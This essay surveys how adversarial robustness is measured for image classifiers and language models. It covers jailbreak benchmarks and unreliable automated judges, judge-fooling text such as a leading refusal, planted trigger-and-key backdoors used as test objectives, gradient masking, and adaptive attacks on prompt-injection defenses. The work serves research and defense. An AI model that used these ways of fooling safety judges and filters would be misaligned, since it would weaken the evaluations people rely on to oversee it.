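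Chao and colleagues chose not to standardize the attack code because they expected good attacks to differ from one defense to another. They archive each attack's inputs, the model's replies and the verdicts so that other groups can check a reported result. They also record the number of queries an attack makes but don't limit it. Against Vicuna, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, while an attack that refines its prompts with a second model used 34. Their benchmark also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics to detect defenses that refuse everything.

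StrongREJECT focuses on the requests and the judge. Souly and colleagues complained that older collections contained duplicates and requests that no model could answer. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests asked for the same kind of bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a paper's claim that translating requests into a little-spoken language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent, much like those Nguyen and colleagues later got from Vicuna.

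The StrongREJECT judge gives marks for specificity and for how convincing a reply is, each scaled from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2} .$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0, and a rambling reply scores little more.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies on the same scale. Keyword matching gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average, and it tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Scores from the StrongREJECT instructions were only 0.01 higher than the human ratings on average, and the rank correlation was 0.85.

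They also found that counting refusals is misleading partly because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on a harmless multiple-choice exam.

Results from one of these benchmarks still can't be compared with results from another. A program that doesn't run can count as a success on HarmBench, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's willingness from its ability. The same reply might score poorly on StrongREJECT, which measures both. HarmBench limits replies to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while JailbreakBench limits them to 150 by default.

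### Closed models that change without notice

RobustBench can re-run old classifiers from their stored checkpoints, but no benchmark can do this for a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. The developer can change the model or the filters around it without notice, so a later test may be of a different system even if the model's name is the same.

Chao and colleagues saw an attack's success rate fall on their own benchmark, JailbreakBench. GCG inputs computed on Vicuna originally worked on GPT-3.5 for 47% of requests. After they released the inputs, the attack's success on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which they think was probably due to safety patches. The result changed even though they had named a dated version of each model. A new attack tested on the patched service might have scored lower than GCG originally did, even if it was stronger.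 JailbreakBench therefore records the date of each evaluation.

A patch may block only the published inputs. The lower attack success rate is then accurate for those inputs but is weak evidence of whether a new search for attacks would succeed.

Using a closed model as the judge causes the same problem, because an update to the judge can change every later score even if the models under test stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a closed judge may change without notice or disappear within a year. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 90.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 90.7%, and they chose Llama partly because anyone can keep a copy.

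Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only models they can download. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did so partly for this reason and partly because providers of closed models often suspended accounts for submitting harmful text. But the strongest models are closed, so the results that are easiest to reproduce don't cover the systems whose safety matters most.

### Comparable scores can still be wrong

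A standard can make scores comparable, by having everyone measure the same thing in the same way, without making the measurement valid. For example, HarmBench removes one source of confusion by fixing reply length at 512 tokens. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a harmful reply should not become harmless because the model keeps writing. When ASR changes with reply length, the more likely cause is a judge whose errors depend on length, and fixing the length leaves those errors in place.

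A judge that does well on one test may do poorly on another. HarmBench's judge had almost no bias in the test by Souly and colleagues. In a test of 300 replies by Chao and colleagues, it agreed with human experts only 78.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless replies. Many of those errors came from ordinary requests that resembled harmful ones. Souly and colleagues had not included such requests.

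*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for automated judges. It describes attacks on four models using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge flagged some of the replies as harmful, but people who labelled 6,642 of those flagged replies rated only 1,437 as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average.

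These replies were unusually difficult to classify because one judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The result shows that judges are unreliable on the replies that decide an ASR, not that they are wrong about half of all replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying an ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the judge missed, and nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had called safe.

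Repeated attempts increase false alarms as well as real successes. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, each independently. After 90 attempts at each request, the measured attack success rate will be about 60%. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and its score was among those most inflated by the judge's false alarms.

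In *Style Over Substance* (September 2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested whether judges respond to a reply's tone rather than its content. They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench's archive, half harmful and half refusals, and added a fixed piece of text before or after each. The replies themselves stayed the same, so a good judge should not have changed its verdict. They tried nine such additions on eight judges.

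Adding text before the harmful content barely changed most judges' verdicts, but a few judges made serious errors. When a brief refusal came first, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Instructions to ignore tone and grade only the content reduced that 19.9% to 1.7%. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same text twice, its verdict changed only 0.5% of the time. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filtering model, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when an introduction presented the text as course material. Another filtering model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%.

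The largest errors came from additions that made a false or contestable claim. Additions that changed only the tone altered, on average, at most about 2% of verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also used mostly small or mid-sized judges and did not test the official judges of HarmBench or JailbreakBench. Still, their results show how a shared judge could favour one defense over another. If a model tends to open with a refusal and then comply, GPT-4o-mini would give it a lower ASR than an equally harmful model that complies at once, so teams that all followed the same procedure could still get the ranking wrong.

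A valid comparison does not always require an identical procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech from a system used in English and French in Canada. Testers need one definition of toxic speech for both languages, but different test questions and probably different judges. Research groups could likewise, in principle, compare jailbreak results without a common benchmark if they agreed on what counts as success and how many attempts to allow, and if each measured its own judge's errors. However, the papers that Mazeika and colleagues surveyed differed even in the reply length they used.

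## The proposal to study narrower problems that can be measured

One response to this disorder is to postpone measuring harm and study smaller problems whose outcomes can be checked exactly. Schwinn and colleagues make the strongest recent case for this approach. They argue that robustness researchers spent much of the past decade improving target metrics while neglecting rigorous, standardized evaluation. Most of the resulting defenses were flawed, and the effort produced little measurable progress. They expect research on language models, where evaluation is harder, to repeat the mistake.

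This diagnosis fits defenses such as feature scattering better than it fits adversarial training, which kept improving over the same years. Part of the complaint is also that researchers chase metrics, which is in tension with proposing more measurable objectives. The proposal therefore depends on finding objectives whose scores are hard to raise without making models more robust.

### Five remedies and a hidden key

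Schwinn and colleagues want simpler datasets, objectives that need no judge, and experiments on open models that other groups can download and retest. They also want community leaderboards, and they want reviewers to value results that can be compared with earlier ones.

Their example of an objective that needs no judge is a model trained to withhold a key until it receives a known trigger. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so a tester only has to check whether the key appears in the output. The purple experiment worked in much the same way, but nobody knew in advance whether a successful input existed. With a hidden key, the tester knows that the trigger works, so an attack that finds nothing on an undefended hidden-key model has missed an input that would have succeeded.

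A test like this can therefore measure how good an attack is, which a score under attack cannot do. If a tester trains 50 models, each with its own key and trigger, and an attack extracts 40 of the keys, the attack has missed 20% of the planted weaknesses. It may not miss the same share of real jailbreaks, because an ordinary model may have thousands of inputs that jailbreak it, and a single arbitrary trigger could be much harder to find than any of them.

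### What the group did next

Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. The group's later papers give some idea of how the remedies work in practice.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging create noise that sometimes makes a fair comparison impossible. Some of the group then built a shared toolbox, *AdversariaLLM* (2025), with 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. While building it, they found errors in earlier attack code, including mistakes in how it split a conversation into tokens. Fixing these errors raised the success rate of an existing attack by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and algorithm. A team that compared its own attack with the faulty version could easily have credited its method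 with an improvement that came from the bug.

That is good evidence for shared, tested code. But *AdversariaLLM* also reports that few researchers had adopted earlier toolkits and that new papers often relied on custom code. Publishing a standard is evidently not enough to get people to use it, which may be why Schwinn and colleagues also appeal to reviewers.

Simpler datasets have helped less so far. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, another paper from the group, introduces ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which automated judges agreed best with people. This raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Even 70% may overstate their accuracy, because the researchers chose the requests using the same human labels they measured accuracy against.

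Limiting the benchmark to what judges handle well also changes what it covers, and could leave out serious harms. For instance, judges may recognize explicit violence more easily than subtle propaganda. ReliableBench gives up some realism, and its judge is still wrong 30% of the time. Using a hidden key gives up far more realism but removes the need for a judge.

### Why language models are harder to study

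Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation for more pessimistic reasons in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that the move from image classifiers to language models made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

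| | Small pixel changes | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The classifier picks a wrong label | The model produces "harmful" text, which has no formal definition |
| Limit on the attacker | A maximum change to each pixel value | Usually none |
| Search for attacks | Follows gradients through continuous pixel values | Must choose among discrete words; human experts often do better |
| Cost of a defense | Lost accuracy on a test set | Lost usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks |
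| System under test | A fixed model that researchers can inspect | Often a closed service that changes without notice |

An attacker who alters an image has to keep it close to the original, because the correct answer depends on the input. Jailbreak attackers have no such limit because they seek output that the model should never produce, whatever the input. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. That would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can trivially make it inaccurate.

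Success is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because the attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making the model send an email, and a program can check whether it happened. But the attacker can still write anything, so limiting and searching the space of attacks is just as hard as it is for jailbreaks.

Rando and colleagues also give a reason to avoid judges that is unrelated to their accuracy. A defense could run the benchmark's own judge on each reply and block whatever the judge flags. The defense would then be guaranteed a perfect score, even if the judge missed half of the harmful replies.

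The claim in the new title is stronger than the argument supports, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, it is hard to know that there has been none. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. They object that this is an improvement in typical cases, while most models still give harmful help under a determined attack.

### Two reasons to write a paper

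Rando and colleagues see at least two valid reasons for research in this field: to expose real security vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They ask authors to state which one applies.

A paper that exposes a vulnerability doesn't need a formal definition of harm. If researchers get a deployed model to give plainly dangerous help, the developer can act on that without knowing the exact success rate or how the attack compares with others. But to understand scientifically why one defense works better than another, researchers have to measure both in the same way and build on the result, so Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for that kind of work.

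This distinction limits the claim that benchmarks are necessary to research meant to accumulate. Even for that research, Rando and colleagues call only for a precise problem. A public leaderboard or a standard attack would go beyond that.

Many defense papers do not fit neatly under either heading. A company that adds a filter to its chatbot wants to know how much harm the filter prevents. Neither one successful attack nor a score on a formal sub-problem measures that. The company needs to measure the real, badly defined problem, and both groups consider such measurements very unreliable.

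### Must the small problem come first?

Both proposals rest on the idea that a field unable to solve a small, formal problem will not solve the large one. Rando and colleagues write that, without progress on carefully scoped problems, they see "little hope" for the security of language models.

For a single classifier, one version of this is a mathematical fact. Let RA(*f*, Δ) be the true robust accuracy of model *f* when the attacker may make any change in the set Δ. With the same test images and labels,

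$$\Delta_{\text{small}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{large}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta_{\text{large}}) \le \mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta_{\text{small}}) .$$

An attacker with more options can still use any attack available to one with fewer. The leading CIFAR-10 model fails on more than a quarter of images when changes are limited to 8/255, so it must fail on at least as many when larger changes are also allowed.

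Failing the formal test implies that a classifier is vulnerable to a real attacker only if that attacker can also make the small changes used in the test. Someone who uploads an image file can make them, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't adjust every pixel the camera records by a chosen amount. A car's classifier could therefore in principle resist stickers and still fail the formal test.

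Keeping a key secret and avoiding the word "purple" are proxies for the real problem, not subsets of it. A model might reveal a key but still refuse to help with a weapon, perhaps because its developer trained it far more on the refusal. Failure on such a proxy is a bad sign, because the proxy removes the difficulty of defining harm and leaves only that of enforcing a rule. But drawing conclusions about the real problem from a proxy is reasoning by analogy, and it needs evidence. The longest test of such reasoning so far is the work on small pixel changes.

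### How far small pixel changes were from real attackers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who produced the panda example in 2014, meant small pixel changes to be a toy problem. They expected it to be easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) later identified well over fifty papers that followed essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Many of those papers presented this as a security problem.

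Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a convincing one. They described more plausible attackers instead:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers won't mind cropping or a visible border, as long as they can watch the fight.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch.
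- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything at all.

The usual motivating example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Defenses that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this attack easier. The current CIFAR-10 leader gets 93.68% of these images right, so an attacker who submits them at random needs about 16 tries on average. Against the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% right, the attacker needs about 200.

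In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its stated limit. When they let the attacker change background pixels freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

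Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the best solutions to the toy problem optimized its metric directly and did not seem to generalize to other threat models. Later results were somewhat more favorable, since adversarial training helps on average against many natural disturbances. But the reversals in ranking between different kinds of limit support the 2018 conclusion.

The long run of broken defenses showed that the toy problem was not easy to evaluate either. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defense from a top security conference. Following the gradient that should have raised the model's error made it more accurate instead. He reversed the direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%. Carlini found this especially worrying because researchers know more about evaluating image classifiers than about anything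 else in the field.

An exact definition of success is therefore not enough to make a problem measurable. A hidden-key problem avoids part of this difficulty because its designers know one of the answers in advance. It is a better toy problem in that respect than the one researchers studied for a decade.

### A narrow objective that carried over

A recent experiment at OpenAI is a more encouraging precedent. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and text returned by outside tools comes last.

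They used only tasks that a short program could grade, such as always including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. They left out jailbreaks because no program could grade them objectively. In each round of training, a second model wrote a lower-ranking message that conflicted with the higher-ranking instruction, tried it on the model in training, and revised it within a fixed number of tries. The program then scored the model's replies to the final message. It checked only whether they followed the higher-ranking instruction, so the score stayed valid whatever the second model wrote. Some tasks counted a refusal as a failure, which stopped the model from succeeding by refusing everything.

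| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed under attack by people who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Conflicts between company and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between company and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Conversations preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers' success rate fell by about two thirds, although the model had never trained on their attacks. This counts against the view that solutions to narrow problems never generalize, and against the claim that the field is making no progress. The training method is a form of adversarial training, so it draws on the work on images. The models trained in that work proved specific to one threat model, but the idea of training against freshly computed attacks carried over to a different kind of system.

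OpenAI was testing its own model, partly on internal tests, and the training made conversations slightly worse. Many of the broader tests also relied on language models as graders, which is hard to avoid. Researchers can train on a narrow objective without a grader, but to find out whether the training helped with the broad problem, they have to measure the broad problem.

Guo and colleagues released the tasks and grading programs. But the gain came from one company with a measurable objective and did not depend on a public ranking, so it supports the call for measurable objectives more than the call for leaderboards.

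### Objections to narrowing the field

Schwinn and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The most obvious is that simple objectives are too far from reality. Supporters can answer that a sub-problem is meant for learning, not for certifying a product. That answer is sound for papers that make no security claims, but many papers on small pixel changes did make them. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for their work, and the same choice would suit research on language models.

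They also suggested a compromise between realism and measurability. Researchers could collect several families of changes that leave an image's content intact, let defenders train on some of them, and test on the rest. The attacks would be more varied than small pixel changes, and the labels would stay exact. But the test would no longer include a search for the worst case, so a determined attacker could still do better.

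Another objection is that benchmarks become obsolete as models change. Stronger open models came out while the study reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was under way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* expects the causes of judge failure to persist in newer models, which is plausible but has to be checked. How quickly a test ages depends on its design. OpenAI's grading programs work with any new attack. Researchers could plant hidden keys in each new model, but only if they can retrain it, and only the companies that own the strongest models can retrain those.

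The objection that people working without a benchmark find the real weaknesses is largely correct. Rando and colleagues report that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst cases, often through role-play, persuasion or long conversations that are hard to express as a formula. A field that rewarded only comparable scores would discourage such discoveries. The split between two kinds of paper is a reasonable answer if reviewers apply it. An attack paper should not need a leaderboard result. Others can turn the weakness into a repeatable test after someone has found it.

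Some researchers prefer to reduce risk by surrounding the model with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated, secret systems. Gilmer and colleagues were more favorable to protection outside the model. For example, if a voice assistant announces each command it receives, a hidden command is less useful to an attacker, even if the speech recognizer is still easy to fool. Safeguards like these can make a product safer even if the formal problem remains unsolved.

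Companies also have to decide what to release before researchers have solved either problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that testers regularly fail to find weaknesses before deployment, and calls for clearer guidance on how to act when robustness tests give only partial assurance. A company can use an exact score on a narrow test to choose between training methods, but it still needs at least a rough estimate of how often its product will fail in use.

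## How defenses come to fit the test

An exact score can still mislead if researchers raise it without making their models more robust. Goodhart's law describes this problem. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. On a robustness benchmark, the pattern is that models with high scores are hard to attack.

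Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways such a link can break:

- Regressional: every imperfect measure contains some error, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck.
- Extremal: the search for high scores leads to unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
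- Causal: someone changes the score without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The adversarial variant doesn't require dishonesty. A benchmark's organizers want robust models, while entrants also want a publishable score, and that difference is enough. Defenses come to fit a test by three main routes:

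| Route | Variant | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the luckiest of many defenses | Regressional | New test images |
| Training on the test's own attacks | Adversarial | Attacks of another kind |
| Making the attack fail without removing the weakness | Extremal if accidental, adversarial if deliberate | An attack designed for that defense |

In the purple experiment, models trained on the test's attacks blocked that fixed set but not newly searched attacks. Adversarial training could have a similar problem with AutoAttack, because it teaches models to resist PGD, which is closely related to AutoAttack's first two attacks. But Scionis and colleagues added two search methods that AutoAttack lacks and got almost the same scores, so the similarity between PGD and AutoAttack seems to explain little of how well these models score.

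### The luckiest of fifty defenses

The effect of luck is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 50% against some attack, and that testers measure each on its own random sample of *n* images. The standard deviation of each measured score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} ,$$

and the highest of 50 such scores lies about 2.25σ above the true value on average.

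| Test images | Standard deviation | Average score of the top defense |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.4 points | 59.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.1% |

If 50 defenses are equally robust, luck inflates the highest score among them. The same thing happens when one team trains 50 versions of a model and reports the best. The inflation is smaller when all the defenses are tested on the same images, because part of the luck is then common to all of them.

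This kind of error is fairly harmless. It shrinks as testers add images, and if they retest the winner on new images, it scores 50% on average again. The error also grows slowly with the number of entries. Even 1,000 defenses would raise the multiplier only from 2.25 to about 3.24. And if some defenses really are better, the top scorer is still the most likely to be the best. Suppose true robustness varies between defenses with a standard deviation of 3 points and the test uses 1,000 images. The true robustness of a defense that scores 7 points above average is then, on average, about 5.5 points above the mean.

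### Why gradient masking is worse than noise

Testing on more images doesn't reduce the error from gradient masking, which is limited only by the model's accuracy on unaltered images. A model that classifies 90% of those images correctly could score 90% under attack and have no robustness.

One such defense can top a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new defense has a 2% chance of masking its gradients. A defense that does so scores 65%, although its true robust accuracy is 5%. All the others have a true robust accuracy of 50% and score close to that. Researchers then build on whichever defense scores highest.

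| Defenses tested | Chance that at least one masks its gradients | Average true robustness of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 41.8% |
| 50 | 64% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 98% | 5.8% |

With only noise, the last column would have stayed at 50% no matter how many defenses researchers tested, but when there are occasional large errors, the result gets worse as researchers test more defenses.

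El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask whether *M* and *G* are still correlated among the highest values of *M*. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the measure higher makes the true result worse. They estimate that, with errors like these, safely picking the top 1% would require an overall correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal.

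Robust accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so theorems about unlimited errors don't strictly apply to it. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that the worst outcomes occur when the largest errors coincide with the worst values of the goal, and robustness scores have this property. If two models each classify 90% of unaltered images correctly, a test can overrate one with a true robust accuracy of 5% by up to 85 points, but one with a true robust accuracy of 70% by only up to 20.

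### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

A 2024 defense shows how large the error can be even when researchers have Goodhart's law in mind. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, wanted a classifier with no single weak point to exploit, and described their goal as an "anti-Goodhart ensemble". The classifier works in three steps:

1. Copy the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and add random noise, shifts, and contrast and colour changes. One network reads all the copies together.
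2. Take predictions from many layers of the network. An attack that makes the last layer see a car usually leaves the middle layers seeing a dog.
3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers.

Under the version of AutoAttack for models with random components, the best classifier without adversarial training scored about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the RobustBench leader's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it scored 48%, against the leader's 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the two scores to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so sampling error alone was about four points. The results can be compared with those on the leaderboard, but RobustBench's rules exclude such models from it.

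Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran this version of AutoAttack only at the end and did not tune against it, but they had used its first two attacks for quick tests during development. They also supported their design of CrossMax with a comparison in which it kept 22% accuracy under attack and the alternatives kept 4% or less. A design can win such a comparison by being more robust or merely by being harder for the attack to search.

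Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its released code. The larger models behind the highest reported scores were not public. The researchers ran AutoAttack, got results consistent with those in the code release, and then looked for signs of masking. A plot of the model's error around an image had sharp spikes, which give a gradient-based search no steady direction. They also retrained the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was missing weaknesses that the researchers had planted.

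They then built an attack for this defense. The main step was to compute altered images on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and to try those images on the real model. They also averaged gradients over many random draws. Each row below adds to the one before it, starting from ordinary PGD:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
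| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second group included Croce and Hein, who had built AutoAttack. The tests used 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but AutoAttack had overstated the defense's robustness by about 51 points on CIFAR-10 (61.8% against 10.9%) and 34 on CIFAR-100. The defense had seemed far better than the standard adversarial training of 2018, which scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, but it is far worse.

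The appearance of the attacks was also misleading evidence of robustness. Attacks on this model produced recognizable pictures of the wrong class, as they do on many robust models, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that models with this property would be robust. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier broken defense had the same property. Recognizable attacks had accompanied robustness in adversarially trained models, but did not in a new design, as in extremal Goodhart.

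### An error in the re-evaluation

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the attack applied the limit of 8/255 relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

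Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, which uses predictions from all 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 13.6% figure, which came from a different model and a different attack. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is still less than half of the 48% originally reported.

He also argued that some successful attacks should not count against the model because they change what people see as well. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the model, such as "road" for a house. Two images are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues also found in their human test that changes of this size can hide an image's original class. Zhang and colleagues saw recognizable patterns in only some of their own perturbations.

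The episode supports some standardization, even for adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. A benchmark could require this check for every attack, including custom ones, because whether an altered image stays within 8/255 of the original doesn't depend on how the attacker produced it.

### Filters that resemble the judge

On language-model benchmarks, a defense can also fit the judge. Using the judge itself as a filter guarantees a perfect score, but Rando and colleagues warn in *Position* that a merely similar filter may do almost as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attacks produce 200 harmful replies, and that the judge recognizes 160 of them and never raises a false alarm:

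| | Filter trained on the judge's verdicts | Filter built independently |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies blocked | 160 | 180 |
| Harmful replies that get through | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, recognized by the judge | 0 | 16 |
| Measured attack success rate | 0% | 1.6% |
| True attack success rate | 4% | 2% |

The filter trained on the judge's verdicts ranks first, although it lets through twice as many harmful replies. A developer could build such a filter unintentionally, such as by training it on the same public data as the judge. Testing with more attacks would not correct the ranking, since the judge would keep missing the same kinds of reply. Testers could detect the problem by having people read a sample of replies the judge passed, or by adding a judge built from different data.

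### Attacks that fit the models

Researchers who design attacks also compete on scores, and many test new attacks on the same few models. Croce and colleagues point out that against the adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard beat the second best by 0.03 points, and the second beat the third by 0.04. With 10,000 test images, those gaps amount to three and four images. Someone could win by that margin just by adjusting an attack's settings to this one model.

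An attack suited to familiar models measures their robustness accurately but overestimates the robustness of unfamiliar designs, so new ideas look better than they are.

Scionis and colleagues tested directly for this kind of overfitting. They chose their combinations of attacks using 17 models and ran them on 13 others. For each model, they measured how close a combination came to the best result that any attack in their collection had found on each image. On this measure, average performance on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, which shows that the attacks did not overfit the models used to choose them. But all 30 models were adversarially trained, so the test does not show that the attacks would work on a design like "Ensemble everything everywhere".

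### Why private tests are easier to fit

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that researchers can fit a defense to their own private test even more easily, because they can adjust the attack as well as the defense. Croce and Hein re-tested published defenses and found many less robust than originally reported, which supports this. A standard attack also makes exaggerated results easier to correct. For example, Zhang and colleagues could reproduce the AutoAttack result and then show how much the attack had missed.

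This is a good argument against relying on tests that teams choose for themselves, but public scores can still be inaccurate. Every team can also see a public attack, so a trick that defeats it can spread from paper to paper.

How much defenses have fitted AutoAttack is a question that researchers could answer by measuring, for each defense *f*,

$$\text{gap}(f) = \text{accuracy under AutoAttack} - \text{accuracy under a strong adaptive attack} .$$

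To test whether defenses have been fitted to AutoAttack, researchers would need a random sample of defenses from before and after its release in 2020, and outside attackers who spend about the same effort on each. They could then measure the gap between each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack and its accuracy under the outside attacks. Nobody could have fitted the earlier defenses to AutoAttack, so their average gap would show how much it misses even without fitting. A larger average gap among later defenses of the same type would suggest fitting. Comparing these gaps with the errors in the defenders' own tests would show whether AutoAttack is still the better test.

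The evidence for fitting so far is suggestive. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, leading adversarially trained models had gaps of at most a few tenths of a point. The three add-on components on RobustBench, all from after 2020, had gaps of about two to seven points, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a gap of about 51. Fitting would produce this pattern, but so would accidental masking, and researchers don't choose which defenses to attack at random. Researchers could check for overfitting to ordinary test sets by collecting one new set of images and running every model on it, but the same check here would require designing a new attack for each defense in the sample.

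## What fixed attacks miss when attackers adapt

Designing a separate attack for each defense is slow, but Nasr and colleagues did it for 12 language-model defenses in October 2025. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers that introduced the defenses had mostly reported success rates near zero. This is the best evidence for the security objection to standard benchmarks, that a defense can stop every attack on a published list and still fail against someone who adapts the attack to that defense.

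### AgentDojo's tasks and stock attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the 12 defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email on someone's behalf. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

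$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

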